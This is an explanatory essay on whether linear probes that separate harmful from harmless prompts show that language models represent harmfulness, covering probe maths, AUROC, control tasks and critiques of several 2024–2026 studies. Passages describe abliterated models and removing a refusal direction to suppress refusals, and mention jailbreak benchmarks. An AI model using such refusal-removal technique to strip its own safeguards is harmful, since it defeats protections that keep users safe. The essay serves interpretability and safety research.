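# Does linear separability of harmful and harmless prompts show that models represent harmfulness?

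## What separability is and what "representing harmfulness" would require

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. On many collections of prompts, probes trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones make almost no errors. Whether this shows that the model represents harmfulness, as people often conclude, depends on what the probe detects and on what "represents" means.

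### From a prompt to a vector

A language model cuts a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

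vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the vector at a token after layer 20 as the token's starting vector plus everything the 20 layers have added to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most probes read it. The starting vector, which depends only on the word, stays in the sum, so traces of the wording can survive through many layers.

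A prompt therefore yields one vector per token per layer, and the experimenter has to choose which to use. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged the residual stream after a single layer over the last eight tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in that study, this turns each prompt into 4,096 numbers. Other experimenters read a single token near the end, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and a late token can draw on the whole prompt. In chat models, the software wraps the user's text in formatting symbols, so the last token of the user's text (the last instruction token) differs from the last token of the whole input (the last prompt token).

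### Training the probe

The experimenter now has a vector x for each prompt and a label, harmful or harmless. The usual probe is logistic regression, which computes

probability of "harmful" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is a vector of weights with as many entries as x, w·x is their dot product, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary. The two sets of prompts are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts all the harmful prompts on one side and all the harmless ones on the other.

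Another method uses less compute because it skips the fitting. The experimenter subtracts the average vector of the harmless prompts from the average vector of the harmful prompts. The result is the difference-in-means direction, or harm direction for short, and a prompt's score is the dot product of its vector with that direction.

Suppose the vectors had two numbers instead of 4,096. Three harmful prompts are at (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and three harmless ones are at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the harm direction is their difference, (3, 1), and a prompt's score is three times its first number plus its second. The harmful prompts score 10, 15 and 17; the harmless ones score 3, 2 and 7. The point halfway between the averages scores 9, and a threshold of 9 classifies all six prompts correctly. Logistic regression with w = (3, 1) and b = −9 has the same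 boundary. Under it, the harmful prompt at (3, 1) has a 0.73 probability of being harmful, and the harmless one at (2, 1) has a probability of 0.12.

Logistic regression would choose different weights, though. On separable data it can always improve its fit by making w longer, so practitioners add a penalty on large weights. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the boundary in this example settles at 2.5 on the first number, and the second number drops out of the score. Both probes classify all six prompts correctly, but they rely on different information.

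The standard measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. In the example, the harm direction orders all nine harmful–harmless pairs correctly. The second number alone orders six correctly, ties two and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with an AUROC of 1 can still mislabel every harmless prompt if its threshold is set too low.

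Perfect separation of the training prompts means little when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, since a flat boundary then exists for almost any labelling. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out prompts. Some also use control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this method.

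A probe only observes. Two other techniques interfere with the model while it runs. Steering adds a direction to the activations, to see what changes in the output: adding (3, 1) to the harmless prompt at (2, 1) moves it to (5, 2), exactly where one of the harmful prompts was. Ablation subtracts whatever part of the vector lies along a direction v, by the formula

x − (x·v / v·v) v

which takes the harmful prompt at (4, 3) to (−0.5, 1.5), where its score along the harm direction is zero. If the output changes, the direction had some causal influence. If it doesn't, Barez and colleagues warn, the model may still use the information, because a redundant copy elsewhere can do the same work.

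### Three things a successful probe might read

Some researchers infer that a model represents harmfulness because harmful and harmless prompts are linearly separable in its activations. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an influential paper on reading and controlling model internals, is an early example. It treated accuracy above 90% on held-out instructions as evidence that the model has a consistent internal concept of harmfulness. Researchers make the same inference about much more than harm. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) describe how people studying vision models train a linear probe and call a factor "represented" if the probe does well. The three consider this test too permissive, since any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows a linear readout.

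For harmful prompts there are at least three candidates for what the probe has found. It may have found a concept of harm: something in the activations that tracks whether fulfilling the request would hurt someone, however the request is phrased. Or it may have found surface cues, features of the text that predict the label without being what the label means, such as the word "bomb", an opening like "Write a tutorial on how to", or a missing full stop. The remaining candidate is a coming refusal. Instruction-tuned models, which get further training after pretraining to follow instructions and decline harmful ones, are often on their way to "I can't help with that" by the time they finish processing the prompt. That state has to differ somehow from the state that leads to an answer. (Researchers have isolated a refusal direction, whose removal suppresses refusals and whose addition causes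 them.)

In an ordinary collection of prompts, harmfulness, alarming wording and refusal by the model occur together, so a probe that detects any one of them will separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly. Determining which one a probe detects requires prompts in which the three don't all occur together.

| Prompt | Score if the probe reads harm | Score if it reads wording | Score if it reads a coming refusal |
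|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, alarming words, model answers | low | high | low |
| Harmful, bland words, model refuses | high | low | high |
| Harmful, alarming words, model complies | high | high | low |
| Harmless, alarming words, model refuses | low | high | high |

"How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program. It belongs in the top row if the model answers it and in the bottom row if the model refuses. Harmful prompts that get an answer are often jailbreaks, which people write to get past a model's safety training.

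The predictions in the harm column are less firm than they look, because a model can misjudge harm. If it refuses the Python question because it has mistaken "kill" for a threat, a probe that accurately reads the model's judgement of harm will also score high, and the bottom row no longer separates harm from refusal. Likewise, a jailbreak may succeed by hiding the harm from the model, in which case a low score fits the harm reading too. The informative outcomes are a low score on a prompt that the model wrongly refuses and a high score on a harmful prompt that it answers, because both count against the refusal reading.

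A probe can also read a mixture. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows how little accuracy reveals about this with a two-line example. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and let N be 1 or 0 for some nuisance attribute, which for present purposes can be alarming wording. Compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

If α = 0.5, harmful prompts score 1 or 1.5 under s₂ and harmless prompts score 0 or 0.5. Every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1, as it is for s₁. But rewording a prompt without changing its harmfulness changes s₂ by 0.5 and does not change s₁.

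This happens with real probes. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using training reviews in which the verdicts on service and food agreed 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, several probes were statistically tied for most accurate. Editing only what a review said about the food shifted their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When the training reviews had no such correlation, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%, so the probes' reliance on food came largely from the training data. Training prompts should also produce a mixed score if nearly every harmful one sounds harmful and nearly every harmless one sounds innocent.

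### The probe and the model

If a probe relies on wording, its accuracy is not good evidence that the model represents harm, but the model may still do so. Suppose someone trains a probe to tell bomb-making requests from cooking tips. Vocabulary is enough to separate the two, so the probe may rely on vocabulary even if the model also tracks harm along another direction. Even if a linear probe failed outright, the question would remain open, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the model may hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

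A probe might also track harm itself, across every rewording anyone tries, even if the model does nothing with that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, explains that this can happen because the experimenter trains the probe separately, on a finished model, so the probe's accuracy has no necessary connection to anything the model does. The review describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

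### A working standard for "represents"

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". In that sense, every model represents everything it processes, and the claim that models represent harmfulness would be trivially true. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that the word no longer identifies a useful theoretical kind. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took a more demanding sense from the philosophy of cognitive science and turned it into three criteria that an experimenter can test: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

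Probes bear on information. In Harding's treatment the relevant quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the label, h the activations and H the uncertainty in bits. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, is never smaller than H(Z | h) in expectation. If half the prompts are harmful, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected error of 0.1 bits on new prompts establishes that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the label. This is a solid result, but a cheap one. The quantity depends on the prompts in use, and where wording predicts the label, activations that record only the wording will pass. So will the text of the prompt itself, before any model has touched it.

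Showing that a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. The experimenter ablates that information, leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, and checks whether performance gets worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model chooses a verb after "the man with the children". If ablating information about grammatical number takes the model from 99% "is" to an even split between "is" and "are", that supports use. A switch from "is" to "was" would not, even if it made the model's predictions worse. It is hard to leave everything else unchanged. In the two-number example above, ablating the harm direction from the prompt at (4, 3) also cut its second number from 3 to 1.5, and if that number had encoded wording, the ablation would have altered that too. Harmfulness is also harder to test because one would expect refusals to drop after removing either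 a concept of harm or the refusal state directly.

The last criterion, misrepresentation, is that an account of representation should explain the model's errors as well as its successes. Suppose a model refuses the Python question because its activations wrongly mark the request as harmful. Shifting those activations towards "harmless", with the rest unchanged, should then make the model answer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a successful probe as evidence of information, worse performance after removal as evidence of use, and better performance after correction as evidence of misrepresentation. Separability shows only that a probe can succeed, so it supports only the first criterion, information.

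Harding offers the criteria as building blocks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and holds that experiments can support a claim of representation to varying degrees. Philosophers also disagree about which criteria to include. Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion and asks instead whether the state helps cause robust behaviour related to the property, meaning behaviour that persists when circumstances change slightly. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses the map to navigate by the ink, so it represents the streets and not the ink. The disagreement matters little here because both accounts require more than an accurate probe.

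### Who decides what is harmful

We can only say a model is wrong about harm if we have a correct answer to compare it with, and in practice that answer is a label someone assigned. People disagree about where harm begins. For example, a question about drug doses could come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning. The prompt sets used repeatedly in this research differ in how they draw the line.

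- AdvBench is a list of roughly five hundred blunt harmful instructions, originally a target for automated jailbreaks.
- HarmBench collects several hundred harmful behaviours, sorted by type, for comparing attacks on models with defences against them.
- BeaverTails consists of questions paired with answers, and its human annotators judged the pair, so the label does not belong to the question alone.
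- Alpaca is a large set of everyday instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", and often serves as the harmless class.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe prompts written as contrasts to them.
- OR-Bench contains prompts that sound harmful but passed the benchmark's moderation as safe, along with a smaller set that the moderation judged toxic.

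Tsatsos, who used the last three, notes that OR-Bench's moderation labels are not an independent ground truth for harm. XSTest defines an unsafe prompt as one that models should, for most applications, refuse. A probe trained on XSTest's labels therefore learns a standard for refusal, regardless of how the model responds to the prompt.

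## Twelve models in which harmful prompts separate almost perfectly

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested separability in twelve small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). For each family, it tested a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, which is an instruction-tuned model with the refusal direction removed from its weights.

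### The experiment

For each model, a harm direction was fitted on 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, and the layer was chosen using another 50 of each. The test set had 670 harmful prompts (370 from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a collection for testing jailbreaks) and 750 harmless ones (500 from Alpaca and the 250 safe prompts of XSTest). HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest were not used in the fitting, so they provide an out-of-distribution test.

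Base models have no chat format, so Llorente-Saguer fed all twelve models the bare prompts. To get one vector per prompt, the main analysis used max-pooling, which keeps the largest value that each entry of the vector takes at any token. A three-token prompt with the vectors (1, 5), (4, 2) and (0, 3) would become (4, 5). The fitting started from the difference in means and then adjusted the direction w to increase

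U(w) = average of 1 / (1 + e^−(w·(x₁ − x₀))) over all pairs of a harmful vector x₁ and a harmless vector x₀

A pair adds nearly 1 to the sum if the harmful prompt scores far above the harmless one and nearly 0 if it scores far below, so U is a smooth approximation of AUROC.

The mean AUROC across the twelve models was 0.982. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the 750 harmless test prompts (seven or eight prompts), the direction flagged 79.7% of the harmful prompts on average. The table gives each model's AUROC, with the percentage of harmful prompts flagged in brackets.

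| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 (84%) | 0.988 (83%) | 0.981 (72%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 (84%) | 0.979 (79%) | 0.974 (75%) |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980 (82%) | 0.988 (86%) | 0.991 (89%) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.970 (71%) | 0.981 (77%) | 0.980 (74%) |

Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.007, and the AUROC was about as high in base models as in the others. Both results count against the idea that these probes only detect a coming refusal. The AUROC also varied little with model size, staying between 0.98 and 0.99 in Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

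A classifier can separate prompts almost perfectly by AUROC and still miss most of the harmful ones at a strict threshold. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same test set but caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. The plain difference in means had an AUROC of 0.975, only 0.007 lower than the optimised direction, but caught 70.6%, about nine percentage points fewer.

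The direction transferred well to new datasets. Against Alpaca, the mean AUROC was 0.992 for unseen AdvBench prompts, 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench. All three harmful sets scored higher against XSTest, with HarmBench at 0.979. This is surprising because many of XSTest's safe prompts contain words like "kill", so a probe that detects alarming words should separate them from harmful prompts less well than it separates Alpaca's everyday instructions. ShieldGemma had the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of about 0.99 against Alpaca and between 0.76 and 0.86 against XSTest.

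This counts against the crudest wording explanation, that the probe just detects frightening vocabulary. But XSTest's prompts are mostly questions, while the harmful prompts in all three collections are mostly commands, and so are many of Alpaca's prompts. A probe sensitive to sentence form would therefore also separate harmful prompts from XSTest's more easily than from Alpaca's.

### The full stop

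Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation mark from every prompt before fitting anything. By the paper's count, all the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts ended in any punctuation. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99 on the original prompts, about the same as the harm direction's AUROC on the same two datasets without the final punctuation.

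The exact counts look doubtful. The paper that introduced AdvBench prints its examples without full stops, and the count for XSTest is 0%, even though most XSTest prompts end in question marks, which the stripping also removes. The argument still holds, because any consistent difference between the two datasets is enough to separate the classes. They would separate just as well if only the harmless prompts ended in full stops.

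Differences in punctuation could help a probe separate the two classes. If an experimenter reads the last token of the text, and that token is a full stop in one class and a word in the other, the starting vectors differ even before the first layer. In a chat model, the last prompt token is the same for every prompt, but attention can carry information about the full stop to it.

If a study compared raw AdvBench prompts with raw Alpaca prompts and did not check the punctuation, its accuracy tells us very little about harm, because the probe could have separated the datasets by whether prompts ended in a full stop. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind, with 300 prompts from each dataset. Its probes read the last token in Llama-3-8B and in two versions with different safety training, and were right about 99.7% of the time, or roughly two mistakes in 600.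 The paper warns that the probe may exploit source, topic or phrasing, since every harmful prompt came from one dataset and every harmless prompt from the other.

Testing a probe on other datasets can reveal some of the superficial cues it has learned. By Llorente-Saguer's count, no HarmBench or JailbreakBench prompt ended in punctuation, so a probe that had learned to rely on the full stop would have scored them as harmless, and the mistake would have been obvious. But an out-of-distribution test can't expose a cue that all the harmful collections share, such as opening with "Write" or "Create". Stripping punctuation is similarly limited, because it removes only the cue that someone noticed.

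Max-pooling may also introduce prompt length as a cue. Adding a token to the end of a prompt can raise the largest value of an entry but never lower it, so longer prompts tend to get larger entries. If harmful and harmless prompts typically differ in length, the pooled vectors will partly reflect that difference. A randomly chosen direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the model, once the sign was flipped where necessary, which hints that the two classes differ in many ways at once. Llorente-Saguer also tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, and its AUROC never exceeded 0.67. The baselines did not include a text-only classifier trained on the stripped prompts, which would have been the most direct check on the remaining wording.

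### Two harm directions from the same activations

The four instruction-tuned models have a chat format, so Llorente-Saguer could read the same activations in two ways, by max-pooling over the tokens or by taking the vector at the last prompt token. Each method gave a harm direction that separated the prompts almost perfectly, with mean AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.991. But the two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, ranging from 63 degrees in Gemma-3 to 78 in Qwen2.5.

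Identical directions would be 0 degrees apart, and unrelated ones would be close to 90, because nearly all pairs of random directions in a space with a thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular. An angle of 73 degrees corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3, so moving a vector one unit along one direction also moves it about 0.3 units along the other. The two directions overlap far more than they would by chance, but most of each is still perpendicular to the other.

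Two such different directions can both separate the classes because the classes differ in many dimensions. If harmful prompts clustered around (3, 3) and harmless ones around (0, 0), either coordinate alone would separate them, even though the two axes are perpendicular. The real activations seem to be similar, since each direction also separated the classes in vectors obtained by the other method, with mean AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.940.

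The two methods may detect different things. Other researchers use the difference in means at the last prompt token to find the refusal direction, so one direction may have more to do with refusal and the other with harm. Alternatively, both directions may reflect a single feature. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that the angle is consistent with both explanations.

Further training can also rotate the direction. Between the base and instruction-tuned models of three families, it turned by 17 to 39 degrees, and using the base model's direction on the instruction-tuned model lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. Tsatsos likewise found rotations of up to 35 degrees with little loss of accuracy. In Gemma-3, however, the direction turned by 73 degrees (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). The prompts remained separable, but the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts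 in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 75.1% for that model's own direction.

### Removing a direction and fitting another

If a model stored harmfulness along a single direction, a new probe should fail to separate the prompts once that direction is removed. Llorente-Saguer tested this on the four instruction-tuned models by ablating the difference-in-means direction from every vector and fitting a new direction to what was left. With max-pooled vectors from bare prompts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.598, and the two Qwen models were close to chance at 0.516 and 0.540. At the last prompt token it fell less, to 0.780. The paper reports this second test twice with different results, giving Llama-3.2 an AUROC of 0.813 in one place and 0.601 in another. Ablating the last-token direction from the max-pooled vectors changed the AUROC by no more than 0.020. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the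 signal is concentrated along one direction, but that which direction depends on how one reads the activations.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) got a very different result from a similar test in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They divided harm into 55 categories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and trained a separate linear probe for each on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy. They then removed the direction of each probe's weight vector from the model's activations and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were still right about 87% of the time.

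The studies used different models and prompts, but they also removed different things, which may explain much of the contrast. Removing the difference in means gives the harmful and harmless prompts used for fitting the same average vector, and therefore the same average score along every remaining direction. No linear boundary can then separate those prompts perfectly, whatever the model represents, because perfect separation would require their average scores to differ. A new direction can still do better than chance if the two distributions of scores have different shapes, but a large drop is to be expected.

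Removing a probe's weight vector does not have this effect. In the six two-number prompts from the first section, the harmful ones are at (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2) and the harmless ones at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1). Removing the difference in means, (3, 1), leaves only the direction (−1, 3), along which the harmful prompts score 0, 5 and 1 and the harmless ones −1, 6 and 1. Both averages are 2, and the AUROC is 0.5. Logistic regression with a vanishing penalty used only the first number, so removing its weight vector leaves the second number intact, which has an AUROC of 0.78. The signal in the same six points can therefore look concentrated or spread out, depending on which direction one removes.

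There are also reasons to doubt that the 55 probes detected harm. Each was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on HarmBench prompts and school maths problems, mean accuracy dropped to 65%. They also looked for the words in other texts that the probes scored highest. For the weapons probe at layer 16, the top ten words included "terrorism" and "security" but also "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield".

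### Should one concept have one direction?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, which suggests that harmfulness should have a direction too. But harmfulness is not an obvious candidate for a single direction. Tax fraud and racial abuse have little in common besides being harmful, and a model could represent each separately without representing harm in general. Shah and colleagues cite several studies that treat truth, safety and refusal as having more than one dimension.

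The weight vectors of the 55 probes were nearly parallel. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. That direction could be a general harm feature shared by all the categories. But every probe also had to separate questions in one dataset from instructions in Alpaca, and a difference in style between the two would push all 55 probes in the same direction.

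Counting directions doesn't resolve the matter, because even a single difference between two classes can yield several. The difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀, ignores how the vectors vary within each class. A classical alternative, Fisher's linear discriminant, takes that variation into account by using

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together within a class. The two directions agree if the variation is the same in every direction and can be far apart if it is not. Finding two harm directions is therefore weak evidence for two harm concepts. Nor does a single direction imply a single concept, since a probe can mix harm with alarming wording, as in Klein's example.

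The 73-degree result undermines the common habit of referring to "the harm direction" of a model, as though a probe had located where the model encodes its judgement of harm. By the paper's own account, Llorente-Saguer located a direction that separates the classes under a particular way of reading the activations. Finding out whether the model uses that direction, the other one or neither requires steering and ablation during a run.

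### Which layer to read

Researchers usually probe the middle layers, where they expect a general property of the prompt to be clearest. They reason that vectors in the first layers still mostly reflect the individual words, while those in the last layers largely serve to predict the next token.

In an early result of this kind, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes at every layer of the chat version of Llama-2-7B in *JailbreakLens*, and accuracy approached 99% from around layer 10. Their harmless prompts were better matched than Alpaca's because GPT-4 had made them by rewriting AdvBench prompts, for example changing "how to steal personal information" to "how to protect personal information". They concluded that the model encodes safety concepts in its hidden states. Three kinds of probe gave similar results, which they took as evidence that the separation reflects the model's encoding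 of harmfulness rather than the structure of a particular probe. This agreement does make the choice of probe a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out wording, because all three probes used the same prompts, and the harmful and harmless versions contain different words, such as "steal" and "protect".

In *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of probes trained on jailbreak prompts also rose with depth, from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers, but its probes detect harmful behaviour by the model rather than harmful prompts.

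But the pattern is far from universal. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, the AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onward and stayed high. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, accuracy was about 99.7% at the early, middle and final layers. In Qwen2.5, the harm direction did worst in the middle layers, and its AUROC fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 of 24. Those layers still contained the information, since a method that scaled all vectors to the same length and scored them by their angle to a fitted direction stayed above 0.95 there. The layers selected using Llorente-Saguer's validation prompts ranged from layer 5 of 16 in Llama-3.2 to layer 22 of 24 in Qwen2.5.

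Similar probe accuracy across layers should make us more suspicious that the probe relies on wording. The model has done little processing by the early layers, so if a probe is already nearly perfect there, separating the prompts probably doesn't require information about what a request would lead to. Equally high accuracy in late layers then adds little evidence that the model represents harmfulness, because the probe may be using the same cues, which persist in the residual stream.

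Transfer to new data gives a better reason for choosing middle layers. Shah and colleagues found that their probes were about equally accurate at most depths on data similar to the training set. On HarmBench prompts, the probes were most accurate at intermediate layers and tended to misclassify the prompts as safe near the first and last layers. They suggest that the outermost layers more strongly reflect patterns specific to the training prompts. Probes on their second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, did much worse on HarmBench overall, so this too may vary between models.

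### From accuracy to a claim about the model

Some researchers draw much stronger conclusions from this kind of accuracy than Llorente-Saguer does. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that information relevant to safety "already lives in LLM hidden states, organized in linearly separable form". *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which studies AI agents, treats safety as a concept that models represent linearly because a linear probe can distinguish safe from unsafe sequences of actions.

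The evidence in *Safety Beyond the Interface* is weaker than the conclusion in two ways. The probes' F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 99% on direct requests from the WildJailbreak dataset but only 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of labelled conversations. Khatri and colleagues also used a nonlinear probe, a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters. It can separate prompts with a curved boundary, so its success does not show that a flat boundary would separate them. A network of that size can also learn a lot about harmful prompts from its own training examples, including distinctions that the language model does not make.

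## What a probe scores with random labels and on an untrained network

A probe's score depends on the probe, the prompts and the model. Researchers use two baselines to estimate how much the model contributes. In the first, they keep the model and randomise the labels, which measures how much the probe can learn by itself. In the second, they keep the labels and randomise the model's weights, which measures how high a probe can score before the network has learned anything. Harm probes easily beat the random-label baseline, but on ordinary prompt collections their lead over an untrained network is much smaller.

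### Why separating the training prompts proves nothing

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of n points a flat boundary can separate. A labelling puts each point in one of two classes, so n points have 2ⁿ labellings. If the points are in general position (in a plane, this means that no three lie on one line), the number of separable labellings in d dimensions is

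2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. Three points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is all of them. Four points give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which opposite corners match.

If n points in d dimensions are in general position and n is at most d + 1, every labelling of them is linearly separable. The boundary w·x + b = 0 has d + 1 adjustable numbers, and requiring w·x + b to equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other gives only n linear equations, which always have a solution under these conditions.

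Fitting a linear probe to 1,000 prompts in a model with 4,096 numbers per vector means solving 1,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns, a weight for each number plus a bias. A flat boundary exists for each of the roughly 10³⁰¹ ways to label the prompts, including labellings by coin toss. The linear separability of harmful and harmless training prompts in such a space is therefore no evidence about the model. Shah and colleagues trained each of their 55 probes on twenty prompts, so each probe could have fit any of the 1,048,576 possible labellings.

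With enough prompts, a linear probe can no longer fit most random labellings. By Cover's formula, the share of labellings of n prompts that it can separate in d dimensions equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. With 4,096 dimensions, it can separate nearly all labellings of 7,500 prompts, half the labellings of 8,194, and almost none of the labellings of 9,000.

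Few harm-probing experiments use that many prompts, but testing on held-out prompts solves the problem with fewer. If a coin toss decides each label, nothing the probe learned in training can help it predict the label of a new prompt, so it will be right about half the time. On 1,000 held-out prompts, its accuracy will usually land between 47% and 53%. Llorente-Saguer's mean AUROC of 0.982 on held-out prompts thus can't come from memorising. The activations must contain some regularity that goes with the label, but it could be any difference between the two sets of prompts.

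### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't rule out memorisation when the same items appear in both the training and test data. For example, a probe that labels words with their part of speech will be given "the" thousands of times in training and again in the test. It may have learned which label goes with each word without using any grammatical information from the language model.

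Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They worked with 45 part-of-speech tags and gave each distinct word a tag drawn at random, which the word then kept in every sentence. If "run" drew the tag for adverbs, every "run" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb. Nothing in the language model could correspond to this arbitrary assignment, so the probe has to learn it word by word. They then defined

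selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The model was ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates most transformers. The table gives results for its first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, with restricted weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
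| Neural network, with a smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large network raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The network could learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, and to be wary of neural-network probes like the one Khatri and colleagues used to detect harmfulness.

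Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what the model has computed about the sentence.

### An objection to control tasks

The argument holds only if control-task accuracy depends on the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by running the same control task on a trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe learned the arbitrary tags with 48.75% accuracy on the trained model and 35.76% on the random one. When the probe was a small neural network, accuracy fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. Since the probes were the same for both models, control-task accuracy must also depend on how easily a probe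 can read word identity from the activations.

Hewitt and Liang's results also show that selectivity depends on both the probe and the model. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's accuracy on the control task, which is 71.2% at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at the second. They used this variation to compare layers.

The two baselines can rank methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues' method trains a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input, that gets the model to output the tag. On GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix scored 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.84%. By that measure, the prefix learned the least by itself. But on the trained model its selectivity was 19.80, compared with 40.81 for the linear probe, which would rank it worst of the methods tested.

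### What random labels can show about harm

In harm probes, each label belongs to a whole prompt, and each prompt normally appears only once, so the experimenter can't give a prompt a random label in training and test the probe on the same prompt later. The experimenter can instead shuffle the labels among the prompts, but then the probe scores about 50% on held-out prompts by design.

Experiments on other tasks confirm this. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences in a task with two possible answers, and the control probes' mean accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that probes with shuffled labels stayed below 56% on tasks such as choosing the right verb form.

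For a harm probe, selectivity measured this way is its accuracy minus 50 percentage points. A probe that is right 99% of the time scores 49, close to the maximum. A classifier that reaches 99% by checking for a full stop gets the same score, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to every surface cue as well as to harm. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. For harm, high selectivity rules out memorising but not reliance on surface cues.

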